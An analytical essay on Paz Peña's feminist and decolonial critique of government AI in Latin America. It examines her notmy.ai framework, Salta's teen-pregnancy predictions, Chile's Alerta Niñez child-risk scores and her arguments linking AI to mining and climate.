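# Paz Peña's feminist and decolonial critique of AI in Latin America

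## Who is Paz Peña, and what does she ask of a government AI system?

Paz Peña is a Chilean researcher and digital-rights activist who studies how governments and technology companies use artificial intelligence in Latin America, and whom that use harms. Much of her writing on the subject is part of notmy.ai, a project she created with Joana Varon, the founder and director of the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights. They examine algorithmic decision-making systems (software that scores, ranks or sorts people to guide or make an official decision). Their most detailed studies concern poor women and children. They first ask whether a government should have such a system at all.

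Peña was director of advocacy at Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, for eight years, according to the biographical note in the Feminist Internet Research Network's *Not My AI*, the main report of the notmy.ai project. She co-created Acoso.Online, a website that advises people whose intimate images were published without their consent. She has also served as secretary of Al Sur, a group of 11 digital-rights organisations from seven countries, and on the council of Coding Rights. In 2021 she founded the Latin American Institute of Terraforming, which deals with technology and the ecological crisis, and in 2023 she published the book *Tecnologías para un planeta en llamas* ("Technologies for a burning planet"). Her 2025 Mozilla fellowship supports research on AI data centres in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Paz Peña* profile.

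### The argument of "Decolonising AI"

Peña and Varon made their general case in *Decolonising AI* (2019), an essay for the yearbook Global Information Society Watch. They begin with Salta, a poor province of Argentina, where officials used a database of 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19 to predict teenage pregnancy. Peña and Varon ask whether anyone should be drawing conclusions from such data at all.

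Peña and Varon argue that every model simplifies. Somebody decides which facts about a person to record and which to leave out, and those decisions reflect the maker's aims. They quote the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics". Officials nevertheless treat the results as neutral because they assume that whatever an algorithm recommends is mathematics and must be true. This error mostly affects poor people. O'Neil observed that in the United States machines process the masses while the privileged deal with people, and Peña and Varon see the same division in Latin American anti-poverty programmes.

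A person has some say in how others see her, but Peña and Varon argue that she cannot renegotiate the fields and risk category that represent her in the database. In the essay's terms, a "system identity" replaces her "social identity". The state decides from above who counts as a beneficiary, and they state that none of the systems they discuss came out of a participatory process of any kind, whether with specialists or with the communities affected.

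The last step concerns the supplier. Governments buy these systems from companies or universities, or develop them jointly, in arrangements that Peña and Varon call "neoliberal consortiums". By neoliberal they mean policies that favour markets, private providers and small welfare budgets. They suspect that public money for university "innovation" brings commercial values into the design. This is the least developed part of the essay, as they give little evidence for the idea and propose it as a subject for further investigation.

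They call their approach decolonial because it looks for power relations that formed under colonial rule and persist in knowledge, the economy and technology. One example they see is the treatment of poor people as raw material for somebody else's data processing. The approach is also transfeminist. They take this term from the Mexican philosopher Sayak Valencia, and it describes a feminism that rejects a fixed idea of "woman" and treats gender together with race, class and migration.

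Peña and Varon support diversity, but they think that hiring more varied developers, a common proposal for making AI systems fairer, leaves a system's purpose unchanged. Following the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, they hold that a society's dominant interests shape its techniques and determine where those techniques spread. On that view, a team contracted to rank poor families will do so even if it is diverse.

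Peña and Varon criticize published ethics principles for a similar reason. A review from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found that such principles converge on eight themes, including privacy, accountability, fairness and human control of technology. In their Feminist Internet Research Network report, Peña and Varon object that none of the eight came from a debate about power. Such principles cover how to build a system, but not why anyone should build it, who asked for it, who profits or who loses.

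Their objection to human rights is milder. Varon and Peña (2022), in *Not My A.I*, grant that human-rights frameworks give humanity important goals, but add that "Rights are not universally accessed". They also object that rights law does not go as far as examining who holds power over whom. In practice, they rely on human-rights frameworks a good deal. They take the term "digital welfare state" from Philip Alston, a former United Nations rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. It means a state that uses data and automated systems to run social protection, and often to monitor the people who receive it. They also obtained many of their documents through laws on access to public information, which are themselves a product of rights advocacy.

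### The notmy.ai map

For notmy.ai, Peña and Varon gathered examples through desk research and a questionnaire circulated among digital-rights networks in the region. By April 2021 they had found 24 projects in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay. They sorted these into five fields: courts, education, policing, social benefits and public health. Several projects were pilots or had only just begun.

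The two authors warn that the map is incomplete because governments in the region disclose little. A project that a ministry announces to the press with great promises can be hard to trace afterwards. They wanted to show general trends, and to show that the public sector was already using AI.

The map also does not show what share of government systems does harm, because Peña and Varon included a project only when they judged it likely to harm gender equality. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2022), which leads the research network behind the report, obscured this in its announcement. It wrote that the research had found likely harm in 24 "of the projects mapped", as if the researchers had examined a larger group.

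The published total does not seem to have grown. Coding Rights (2022) repeated the figure of 24 and the date of April 2021 in a submission to a commission of jurists drafting an AI law for Brazil's Senate, although its list of countries leaves out Mexico. The project page, Coding Rights' *Why Is Artificial Intelligence a Feminist Issue?*, invites new entries but gives no later count.

The Senate submission also contains a separate survey that suggests how much the map leaves out. Coding Rights used Brazil's access-to-information law to ask 45 federal bodies whether they were using or testing AI. By October 2021, 23 had said they were. That is nearly as many bodies in one country as the map has projects in six, though the survey counted any use of AI, harmful or not.

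### Seven features of "oppressive AI"

Peña and Varon drew on this material, earlier critical research and two case studies to list seven features of what they call oppressive AI. One case study covers the Salta system and its offshoot in Brazil. The other covers a predictive risk model in Chile, which applies statistics to past records to estimate how likely a child is to have their rights violated. A system may have some or all of the seven features, and each feature raises a question about the system.

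- Surveillance of the poor: Institutions that manage poverty have a long habit of watching the people who depend on them, and software lets them watch in finer detail. Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, documented the pattern in the United States. Does the system work by monitoring poor people, while richer people escape the same scrutiny?
- Embedded racism: Software can reproduce racial exclusion while looking objective. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and found the most errors for darker-skinned women and the fewest for lighter-skinned men. Is the system likely to repeat existing inequalities of race?
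- Patriarchal design: Many systems sort everyone into two genders or build in stereotypes about sexuality and women's roles. In Brazil, Varon and a colleague found no breakdown of errors by group where agencies used face recognition to control access to public services, so nobody could tell whether it was shutting out transgender people. Whom does the system fit badly, and does anyone check?
- Colonial extractivism: Extractivism is an economy built on taking raw materials from a territory for the benefit of others. Peña and Varon extend the word to personal data, and they also count the minerals and energy that computing consumes. Who supplies the data and materials, and who keeps the value?
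- Automation of neoliberal policy: Targeting means giving social benefits to selected people judged most in need, instead of to everyone as a right. Software can make that political choice look like a technical one. Does the system automate the rationing of help?
- Precarious labour: People on low pay and without job security label the images and clean the databases on which AI depends, work that Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri named "ghost work". The authors' own question is "Who takes care of your database?"
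- Lack of transparency: Peña and Varon regard an AI system as an assemblage of values, people, places and processes, so publishing the code would not be enough. Can the wider community check the answers to the other six questions for itself?

Much of the research behind these categories comes from the United States, as the authors acknowledge, and Latin America enters mainly through their cases.

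The list is useful as a set of prompts for an official or a journalist, but much weaker as a test. Peña and Varon give no threshold at which a system becomes oppressive and no weights, so secret contracts count for as much as racial bias. They also do not specify what evidence justifies a tick or how to resolve a disagreement between two assessors. They conclude that the Salta system ticks all the boxes and the Chilean one most of them, but a reader cannot tell what result would have cleared either.

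Some of the categories also do little to distinguish one system from another. Nearly all digital equipment contains mined minerals, so a hospital's appointment software would fall under extractivism just as a child-risk model does. The two case studies also helped produce the categories, so applying the categories to those cases is not an independent test.

Peña and her co-author would probably accept much of this. They say the framework is "not written in stone" and expect others to reshape it for each context. Instead of a threshold, they offer something closer to a burden of proof. They want governments to check for oppression before they build, and they presume the worst of any system that neither exposes the powerful nor involves its users in development. The word "users" fits poorly here, since caseworkers use a child-risk score and families are its subjects. Elsewhere in the report,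 they ask whether the developers belong to the group that the system targets, which is closer to their concern.

Coding Rights made a similar argument to the Brazilian Senate, writing that a system aimed at marginalised communities is very probably causing harm until somebody proves that it isn't. It also hoped that the framework would inspire the bill. Legislators who used the framework would have to supply the thresholds that Peña and Varon left out.

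### Consent where nobody can refuse

Before they built the map, Peña and Varon (2019) used feminist writing on sexual consent to criticise the "agree" button in *Consent to our Data Bodies*. Their criticism also answers a defence a government might give, that people agreed to hand over their data. "Data bodies" is their phrase for the self made up of a person's records.

The liberal idea of consent assumes a free, rational and independent individual. Yolinliztli Pérez, a scholar Peña and Varon rely on, objects that this leaves out power. Before asking whether a woman said yes, one has to ask whether she could have said no and had it count. The feminist writer Sara Ahmed describes subordination as being "deprived of no". Peña and Varon apply this idea to technology. Someone who rejects the terms of a dominant messaging service loses touch with everyone who uses it, so we can infer little about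 what she wants from her acceptance. A person on a low income may have even less choice if the only chat app she can afford is the one her phone plan includes for free.

They divide critics of online consent into two groups. "Critical adherents" want better procedures: shorter policies, more specific choices, and data collection only after a person opts in. A 2019 study of about 500 website contracts in the United States found 99% of them unreadable. "Consent agnostics", such as the legal scholar Julie Cohen and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, would stop relying on consent and limit the flow of data regardless of what users have agreed to.

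Peña and Varon lean towards the agnostics, but they do not give up the ideal. They compare feminist conditions for bodily consent with those in the European Union's data-protection law. Both lists require consent to be active, clear, informed, specific, freely given and reversible. The feminist list also requires it to be ongoing, mutual, fitted to the situation and given between people of equal power. The law allows a single click to meet all its conditions at once. The Berkman Klein Center's launch note, *The Ability to Say NO On the Internet* (2019), presents the study "more as a critical provocation than a recipe".

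The argument is stronger against a state than against a company, because a customer can leave a platform, though with some loss, while a family that needs benefits has only one government to ask. In *Artificial intelligence and consent*, Varon and Peña (2021) give the example of SISBÉN, the Colombian scoring system that determines who may receive social benefits. People who don't let the state share their data with other databases face the threat of losing those benefits. Varon and Peña conclude that consent is not valid when a person has no power to refuse.

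That conclusion has limited force because, under European law and laws modelled on it, consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data, and a ministry can often invoke the public interest instead. Varon and Peña anticipate this and ask in whose interest a system operates if it automates old inequalities. The question is fair, but in asking it they assume that the system does automate them. If a system helped the families it scored, the failure of consent would not be enough to condemn it, and one would have to look at its results.

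They propose treating consent as a collective decision. They cite the 2007 United Nations declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, which forbids states to relocate indigenous peoples without their "free, prior and informed consent", and ask why the same rule should not cover data processing and AI. That rule would require more than a social licence, the claim that a project is legitimate because the affected community accepts it. The community would have to agree before work began and could withdraw consent later.

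Varon and Peña do not explain who would answer for people who claim the same benefit. Many indigenous peoples have their own representative institutions, but these claimants may have nothing else in common. Varon and Peña quote Ahmed's suggestion that people in a safer position may have a duty to say no on behalf of those who cannot risk refusing. That is hard to reconcile with their demand that the affected people should decide, because some of them may want the benefit and not mind the form.

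### Can AI be feminist?

Peña and Varon have also tried to imagine technology they would welcome, using the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, a card game that Coding Rights developed with the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. Participants in a series of workshops proposed values for future technology, such as autonomy, consent, decentralisation, empathy and "non-binary identities", and the organisers turned these into cards. In the GISWatch essay, Peña and Varon suggest picking one or two of the values to judge an existing AI project and propose an alternative. In their later report, they write more confidently that transfeminist values can go into AI systems just as profit, consumerism and racism do now.

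In May 2023 Peña sounded quite different. When Mussa (2023) asked her in an interview for the newspaper *El País* whether a feminist AI could exist, she said it was impossible. She said that AI has to reduce you to a database, so it builds a binary picture of the world in which you are either A or B, with no room for the grey areas she finds most beautiful in feminism. She then added that there must be an AI outside "techno-capitalism", and that "this feminist AI" would first have to show itself whole and give up the idea of technology as a magic wand.

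The two positions are compatible if she meant two things by the phrase. On this reading, software that classifies people can never do justice to them, but it might do less damage if it had different owners and the people it classifies agreed to it. The 2019 essay supports this reading, since part of its complaint about imposed identity was that nobody could renegotiate it. The report's claim about embedding values is harder to reconcile with this reading, because if the fault lies in sorting people, a card with "non-binary identities" on it will not fix a program that sorts them.

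Taken strictly, the 2023 remark also applies to a paper benefits form and to any welfare office that keeps records, since these reduce people to categories too. It doesn't apply to every AI program, because one that translates a document or forecasts a flood need not categorize anyone. Her objection is best read as one about official systems that classify people, which are the ones she had studied.

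The Oracle does not refute her, because it is a way of imagining technology that people can play without building anything. The Feminist Internet Research Network report discusses how to take the Oracle's values "from speculation to action", but its example is its authors' own study of consent, which is an essay. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, notice the same habit across the field, where feminist critics of AI more often dissect existing systems than build new ones.

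Other feminists are more hopeful. Klein and D'Ignazio's *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) adapts seven earlier principles to AI research and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent. Guerra's *Towards a feminist framework for AI development*, published with Peña's former employer, Derechos Digitales, works towards a practical guide for people who want to build AI systems. A feminist vision in GenderIT combines both attitudes. It calls for rejecting some applications outright, including predictive policing, and for meaningful consent and agency over data.

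Varon has since taken her own direction, dropping the term "artificial intelligence" but keeping the ambition to build technology. In *The compost engineers and/sus saberes lentos*, Varon and Egaña Rojas (2024) argue that the term is loaded with the dreams of Silicon Valley and Hollywood and suits feminist technology poorly. They propose "compost engineers" instead, and sketch a prototype meant to reconnect people with the organic decision-making of living systems. But the prototype draws on the study of fungi and soil, and a welfare ministry would not learn from it what to use in place of a risk score.

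## What did the critique find in Argentina's pregnancy predictions and Chile's child-risk scores?

Peña and Varon's two detailed case studies concern systems that governments introduced to reach young people before something went wrong. Both governments were responding to serious problems. In Salta, a province in northern Argentina, mothers under 19 accounted for more than 18% of births in 2017, as Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda report in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (2023). Chile was facing public anger over the deaths of children in care. The dispute is over whether predictions could help, and what harm they did to the families whose records were used to make them.

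### Salta's pregnancy predictions

In March 2018 Microsoft and Salta's Ministry of Early Childhood presented the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social ("technological platform for social intervention"). They meant it to predict which children would drop out of school and which girls would become pregnant. Three weeks later Governor Juan Manuel Urtubey said on television that the technology could give the name and address of a girl "86 percent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy, five or six years in advance.

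The records came from a door-to-door survey of poor neighbourhoods in the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. It reached almost 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. Interviewers noted each girl's age, neighbourhood, ethnicity, country of origin and disabilities, and whether she was or had been pregnant. They also noted how many people she lived with, whether the bathroom had hot water, and whether the head of the household had left school early. They took photographs and GPS positions as well, according to Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That 'Predicted' Teen Pregnancy* (2022). They do not seem to have asked about contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, as Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio note in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (2023).

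For minors, the head of the household gave consent. Families depended on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk, so refusing could feel risky. This is the situation Peña and Varon describe in their argument about consent.

### What the Buenos Aires laboratory found

The main technical criticism, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), came from LIAA, the applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. It examines a method that Facundo Davancens, a Microsoft Argentina employee, had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ministry never published a technical report of its own, but journalists had linked Davancens's document to the governor's claims, and he ended it by thanking the ministry and Microsoft.

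LIAA found a basic error in the way Davancens tested the program. Developers train a program on some of their records and test it on others, to check how well it works on people whose data it was not trained on. Girls with a pregnancy were the smaller group in the survey, so Davancens evened up the numbers with SMOTE, a technique that adds slightly altered copies of records from the smaller group. But he made the copies before he divided the records into training and test sets, so near-identical records of the same girl ended up in both.

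This invented example adds numbers to LIAA's illustration of the effect. Suppose 1,000 girls give only their full names and say whether they have been pregnant, and 100 say yes. A developer adds eight slightly misspelled copies of each of those 100 names, making 900 "pregnant" records and 900 others, then assigns each record at random to the training set or the test set. A program that memorises the "pregnant" names in the training set, and answers "yes" only to those names and close misspellings of them, will pass this test almost perfectly, because the chance that none of a "pregnant" test record's eight near-copies went into training is only 1 in 256. If the program is then tested on 1,000 new girls, 100 of whom have been pregnant, it recognises none of their names. It misses all 100 pregnancies but is still right about 90% of the girls, because the other 900 have never been pregnant.

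Salta's technology coordinator spoke of almost 90% precision, and Wired cites a claim of 98.2% correct predictions. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the true accuracy from such a test, but it did not show that the accuracy was low. Davancens could have fixed the test by dividing the records before copying them.

LIAA also doubted that the girls had answered truthfully, a problem it called "insurmountable". Many families hide a teenage pregnancy, and some pregnancies end in secret. Argentine law then allowed abortion only after rape or when the woman's health was at risk, so girls had good reason not to disclose a pregnancy. Those who hid one appeared in the data as never having been pregnant. A program trained on such answers partly learns which girls admit to a pregnancy.

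The survey's timing was also a problem, because it recorded a girl's circumstances and her pregnancies on the same day. Predicting a pregnancy five or six years ahead requires data on how girls were living five or six years before they became pregnant. At best, LIAA argued, the program could tell whether a teenager was already pregnant or had been. Some of the recorded circumstances may even have resulted from the pregnancy, since a girl who has had a baby lives with one more person. This problem is enough to defeat Urtubey's claim, however well the program did on its test.

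### The missing men and the abortion debate

Peña and Varon's own objections would apply even if the statistics were sound. The ministry collected no data on boys or men, "as if a child could be conceived without a sperm", and they argue that this blamed the girls. The records also covered girls from age 10. A pregnancy at that age results from sexual violence, so a 10-year-old's risk score is in effect an estimate of how likely someone is to rape her. Because the data left out men, officials could use the list to find only the girls.

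The program gave the ministry a list of names with probabilities, but officials never explained what would happen next. When an interviewer asked whether the response included sex education and condoms, the official in charge replied only that his team passed the results to the relevant departments. Pedace and colleagues conclude that prevention was absent from the whole process. This seems to me the scheme's gravest fault, because more accurate predictions would not have fixed it.

 

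Urtubey, who opposed legalising abortion, went on television in the week that Congress opened hearings on it. The ministry's partners included Fundación CONIN, a charity against child malnutrition whose founder, Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion, contraception and sex education. Peña and Varon wrote that the prediction gave opponents of abortion "the perfect excuse" to call new laws unnecessary, because the state could claim to prevent the pregnancies instead.

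The evidence supports the claim that politicians who opposed abortion promoted the platform in the middle of the debate over the abortion bill. It gives less support to Hagerty and colleagues' stronger claim that the makers designed the platform to counter the bill. Peña and Varon themselves put the start of the pilot in 2015, and the survey was over before the 2018 hearings began. UNICEF and a housing charity also took part. CONIN's role may also help explain why nobody asked the girls about contraception.

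### From Salta to Brazil

Other governments took up the platform despite the criticism. Peña and Varon list the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego, and La Guajira in Colombia. In September 2019 Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship agreed with Microsoft to try a related system, Projeto Horus, starting in the north-eastern city of Campina Grande. They cited Microsoft's experience in Salta in their agreement, but gave the tool the different task of detecting "social vulnerability" among families in Criança Feliz, a programme for young children.

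Peña and Varon used Brazil's access-to-information law to ask how well the technology had worked. They write in their Feminist Internet Research Network report that the ministry named three databases of social-programme records but had "no information regarding the margin of error". In December 2020 the ministry added that it had no statistics because the agreement had lasted six months and Criança Feliz was not using the technology. Yet the work plan had required both partners to evaluate the results. Microsoft's representative cancelled an interview after receiving the questions.

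Peña and her co-author call the episode digital colonialism. They document that a ministry tested a company's tool on poor families and could not say whether it worked. They also ask whether Microsoft had access to the records or used them to train other products but got no answer, so the charge that the company extracted data remains unproven.

The Brazilian trial ended in March 2020, but Wired could not establish in 2022 whether Salta province had ever suspended its platform. Pedace and colleagues observe that officials stopped boasting about it after the provincial government changed in 2019. The World Wide Web Foundation had urged the ministry in 2018 to document the platform's impact, but it did not. Early pregnancy remains a concern in the province. UNFPA Argentina's *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026) describes girls, most of whom had not chosen motherhood or could not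 prevent it.

### How Chile scores children

Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez ("childhood alert system") is based on much better statistics. More than a thousand children died in care homes between 2005 and 2016, according to CHRGJ's *Risk Scoring Children in Chile* (2022), an account of a conversation with Peña at New York University. President Sebastián Piñera promised an early-warning system when he took office in 2018, and the Ministry of Social Development and Family invited bids for the work.

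The only bidder was a joint venture between GobLab, a public-innovation laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. It won a contract worth 159 million pesos, about US$231,000. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the project, had already presented her work to ministry staff. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama 2021), a study for Derechos Digitales, criticises the ministry for setting no ethical standards in the tender and asking the bidder to propose them.

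The developers assembled 280 facts from state databases about each of about 3.9 million children who were under 16 on 30 June 2016, including family composition, schooling, household poverty, health risks in early childhood, past contact with social services and crime near the home. They then looked at which children came into contact with SENAME, Chile's state service for child protection and young offenders, over the next two years. The model was best at predicting which children the courts would separate from their families. It adds up a weight for each useful fact, so children score high when their records resemble those of children whom the courts later separated from their families.

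This design avoids two of the errors in Salta. The developers kept a third of the children out of the training data for testing, and they used information from before the outcome. But they warned that officials might have revised some of the older records later, which could add information from after the outcome.

In pairs of one child whom a court later separated from their family and one who stayed at home, the model gave the separated child the higher score about 88 to 95% of the time, depending on the version and the age group. The 5% of children with the highest scores included between 40% and 78% of those later separated. Valderrama points out that the developers did not report false alarms, of which there could be many. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 children, 100 of whom will be separated, the top 5% is 500 children. Even at the best rate, about 78 of those 500 will be separated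 and the other 422 will not.

Separation is also a decision by the authorities, and only an indirect sign of harm. If social workers scrutinize poor or indigenous families more closely, the model will repeat their choices. The developers called contact with SENAME the nearest observable sign that someone had violated a child's rights. Such contact is a weak measure of abuse but a reasonable one for a service that wants to keep families together. Piñera had said that the new childhood authorities should keep children out of SENAME's homes.

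### One input among several

The ministry began a pilot in 2019 at local childhood offices in 12 municipalities. Managers can use the score to prioritize families they already know about and to approach high-scoring families who have not asked for help. The government says the score is only one source of information, that alerts from people who work with children matter more, and that humans make the decision. Valderrama found that once the offices had the system, officials put less weight on using it for prediction and more on using it to record and follow cases.

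Peña and Varon suspect that staff will defer to the score anyway, because the government designed the offices around the tool. They acknowledge that nobody has studied how caseworkers use it, so neither their suspicion nor the government's assurance has been tested.

The developers conceded that the model might miss children at risk in richer families and overstate the risk in poorer ones. They thought this tolerable because a high score leads to an offer of voluntary help, not a penalty. Valderrama answers that a family that never contacted the state may find such an offer invasive. CHRGJ goes further, saying the tool "completely ignores wealthier groups". That is too strong, since the data included private schools and the household registry covers nearly three-quarters of the population. But the state has much more information about families that use its services.

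Valderrama adds that Chile's databases hold more information about mothers than fathers, so more of the model's data is about mothers. This imbalance was already in the records, whereas Salta's pregnancy predictions left men out altogether.

### Race, acceptance and social licence

The developers wrote in their final report that "frankly, we do not see similar concerns regarding race" in Chile to those in the United States. Peña finds this hard to understand, because children's-rights groups had publicly warned about the effect on indigenous peoples and migrants. Indigenous groups have Chile's highest poverty rates, so a score that rises with poverty will probably flag more of their children.

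A few months into the pilot, the government decided to check the data and the model for bias. The Spanish consultancy Eticas did the audit, and the Inter-American Development Bank paid for it. When Peña and Varon asked for the results, the government refused to release them.

Peña also objects to the developers' interest in "service acceptability", the idea that a service fails if families will not use it. They advised staff to approach families with a positive message instead of a list of risk factors, and to begin with newborns, because parents are more open to support then. Peña sees this as an attempt to hide the risk score and shield the machine from scrutiny. The positive message may have had a kinder purpose, since telling new parents that their baby is at high risk could frighten them away from useful help, but it is hard to see how parents can agree to a score they have not heard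 about.

Some of what Peña blames on the developers was the ministry's doing. According to Valderrama, the developers also advised, based on foreign cases, that families should give informed consent and be able to opt out, that the state should own the code, and that the pilot needed an evaluation of its effects and ethics. The ministry described the tool as "targeting", which gave families little information about prediction, and Valderrama found no public consultation.

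Her criticism of the developers' "social licence" argument is stronger. They wrote that acceptance would be easier to win in Chile because citizens were used to the state processing their data to allocate benefits. Peña notes that the phrase comes from mining and similar industries. People have to hand over their data to get help, so being used to it is poor evidence that they accept it. Accepting an income assessment also doesn't mean accepting a prediction of whether a court will take their children.

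### The American and New Zealand precedents

Vaithianathan's team had built similar models before. One helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about possible child abuse. Virginia Eubanks criticised it in her 2018 book as a system that profiles the poor. The developers pointed out to the Chilean government that the county had disputed her claims and posted a point-by-point rebuttal. Eubanks replied that the model has data only on families that use public services, not those that pay privately for help with parenting, so poorer parents get higher scores and more scrutiny. The Chilean developers' concession about richer families supports her on this point.

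In New Zealand, Vaithianathan led work on a model to predict maltreatment from birth. Researchers planned to compare its predictions with what later happened to children, without giving the scores to frontline staff. In 2015 the minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study and wrote on the briefing paper, "Not on my watch. Children are not lab rats." She was apparently most worried that researchers would identify children at risk and not help them. That objection does not directly apply to Chile, where the score is intended for offering help, although Tolley also disliked the idea of officials knocking on doors with predictions.

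Peña argues that Latin America gets systems that richer countries increasingly reject, because companies and researchers expect less resistance in the region. Allegheny County did put its model to use, but results elsewhere were poor. A British local authority dropped a tool for finding families in need because it had not brought the expected benefits. Illinois scrapped one that rated hundreds of children as certain to be injured but missed children who died. These models and their data differ from Chile's, so their results don't show how well Chile's model works, but they are a good reason to publish an evaluation of it.

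Alerta Niñez was still a pilot when Valderrama studied it in 2021, and it is unclear whether local offices still use the score in 2026. Chile's transparency council issued recommendations on automated systems in 2024, and in June 2026 it reported gaps in what public bodies disclose. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026), the council wants public bodies to state what data a system uses, what it cost, whether outsiders helped design it and whether audits exist. A ministry could disclose that an audit exists without publishing it. New data-protection duties take effect in December 2026, and Achá Álvarez, in *Los desafíos para instituciones públicas*, expects them to be a significant challenge for public bodies. She is an official at the social development ministry and sat on the committee that assessed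 the Alerta Niñez tender.

### Do the systems fit the seven categories?

Peña and Varon conclude that Salta and Projeto Horus fit all seven categories and that Alerta Niñez fits most of them. The evidence for these verdicts is uneven, and they qualify the Chilean one with "at least as far we have dug into it".

| Category | Salta and Projeto Horus | Alerta Niñez |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Strong: home visits in poor districts | Strong: fuller records on poorer families |
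| Embedded racism | Suggestive: ethnicity recorded, no error rates by group | Plausible: link with poverty, audit withheld |
| Patriarchal design | Strong: no data on males | Moderate: more data on mothers than fathers |
| Colonial extractivism | Partial: foreign company, access to data unknown | Weak: foreign developers, but nameless data on a protected computer |
| Automation of neoliberal policy | Moderate: Brazil's agreement speaks of optimising resources | Strong: the ministry bought a targeting tool |
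| Precarious labour | None | None |
| Lack of transparency | Strong: no official technical report or results | Strong on the audit and current model, though the ministry released the 2019 report on request |

The verdict on Salta is too broad, because neither case study has evidence about the pay or conditions of the people who collected, cleaned or labelled the data. "Most" is defensible for Chile if one counts Valderrama's finding about mothers, because four categories then have fair support. The extractivism entries cover only personal data, since Peña and Varon do not trace the minerals or energy either system used.

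## Why does she connect AI with mining, water and the climate crisis?

Peña covers the minerals and energy missing from those case studies in separate work. AI runs on machines that have to be built from mined metals, supplied with electricity and kept cool. She argues that the places where this happens bear much of the harm and get little of the benefit. With Danae Tapia she wrote *White gold, digital destruction*, an essay on lithium, the metal in most modern rechargeable batteries. She made the wider economic argument in *Bigger, more, better, faster*, an essay for GISWatch, and returned to both subjects in her 2023 book, *Tecnologías para un planeta en llamas*.

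### Do digital economies use less?

The GISWatch essay is about dematerialisation, the idea that digital technology lets an economy use fewer resources. Peña lists three ways this could happen. People may replace goods with files, for example by streaming an album instead of buying a disc. Digital businesses may displace dirtier ones. Software may help factories and power grids waste less. In 2015 an industry body, the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, said digital technology could cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2030.

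Peña replies that growth can outweigh the savings. She cites a study of Europe between 2005 and 2017, which found that the shift to digital music, books and films had no effect on overall consumption. Another study found that digitalisation had not reduced energy demand as promised, even though equipment had been getting more efficient for decades. New networks also add to waste by making old devices obsolete. The world threw away 53.6 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2019, or 7.3 kg per person.

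This is good evidence against the promise that going digital will by itself reduce resource use. It does not show that the same economies would have used less without computers, and it predates the AI boom.

Peña concludes that it may be time to explore degrowth, a planned and fair reduction in the energy and materials an economy uses. Its supporters think people could live better even if national income fell. Her evidence isn't enough to support her conclusion, because a government could instead cap emissions and water use and let the economy grow within those limits.

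Her book is closer to this second course. In the review *Repensar las tecnologías para encontrar un lugar seguro en el mundo*, Cornejo Silva (2023) writes that Peña wants to convert "techno-capitalism" to serve climate goals rather than end it. By techno-capitalism she means the newest form of capitalism, which treats the world as a potentially endless reserve of data. Governments would place digitalisation under binding environmental rules, make equipment last longer and require technology companies to certify their climate footprint, and workers and communities would have a say. Peña went further that same year when she told *El País* that there must be an AI outside techno-capitalism.

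### Why "Capitalocene"?

Many writers call the present age the Anthropocene, the period in which humans have transformed the planet. Peña prefers "Capitalocene", which puts the blame on capitalism. She told Mussa she wanted to make the political target of her criticism clear, and that it made no sense to discuss the power of big technology companies under a word that refers to humanity in general.

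The word does distinguish a herder in the Atacama Desert from the owners of a cloud company, whose effects on the climate have been very different. It is less useful for Codelco, Chile's largest copper producer, which is state-owned. A public company can also pollute a river, so changing the owner would not be enough to prevent pollution.

Peña objects to treating technology companies as partners in the energy transition partly because of their power. They already hold personal data from people's workplaces and homes. Peña argues that if governments also rely on them to solve the climate crisis, a handful of firms will gain still more influence over what is really a political problem. She accepts that technology is important to the transition but not that it is fundamental. She also doubts the companies' motives, pointing to reports that they use AI to help the fossil-fuel industry produce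 more. A government could answer that it needs the companies' engineering and can buy it without giving them a say in policy. Chile's treatment of data centres makes it easier to judge whether the country has kept such purchases separate from policymaking.

### From the salt flat to the server

Many data centres use lithium batteries to keep their servers running during a power cut until the diesel generators start. The lithium may come from the Atacama salt flat in northern Chile, where companies pump up brine and leave it to evaporate. The mining companies profit and the Chilean state collects royalties, while people living nearby have less water. Raquel Celina Rodriguez's family raised sheep for generations at the Vega de Tilopozo, a wetland on the salt flat. "Now everything is dry," she says in *How the rise of green tech is feeding another environmental crisis* (2025), a BBC report.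 She blames both the lack of rain and the lithium companies, and we can't tell from her account how much each contributed.

Manufacturers, mostly in East Asia, then turn the lithium into batteries and sell them at a much higher price. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Twin transition*, an essay sceptical of combining green and digital policy, describes how many developing countries end up exporting cheap raw materials, importing expensive devices and receiving a growing amount of digital waste.

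A data centre's owner earns the income, and its customers get the service wherever they live. The neighbours get some jobs and tax revenue, but they also live with the wells, diesel tanks and power lines. Someone can profit from the metals in worn-out equipment, and Peña cites an estimate that the electronic waste of 2019 contained raw materials worth US$57 billion. But much of the recycling is informal, and it pollutes the air, water and soil where people do it.

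Copper is also mined for cables and transformers. Global Voices' *The green transition's barren footprint* (2025) reports that when a waste dam failed at a Chinese-owned copper mine in Zambia in 2025, its acidic contents polluted a stream that joins a river supplying five million people. Peña's book describes how 16 Maya Q'eqchi' communities took Guatemala to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over nickel mining permits on their land.

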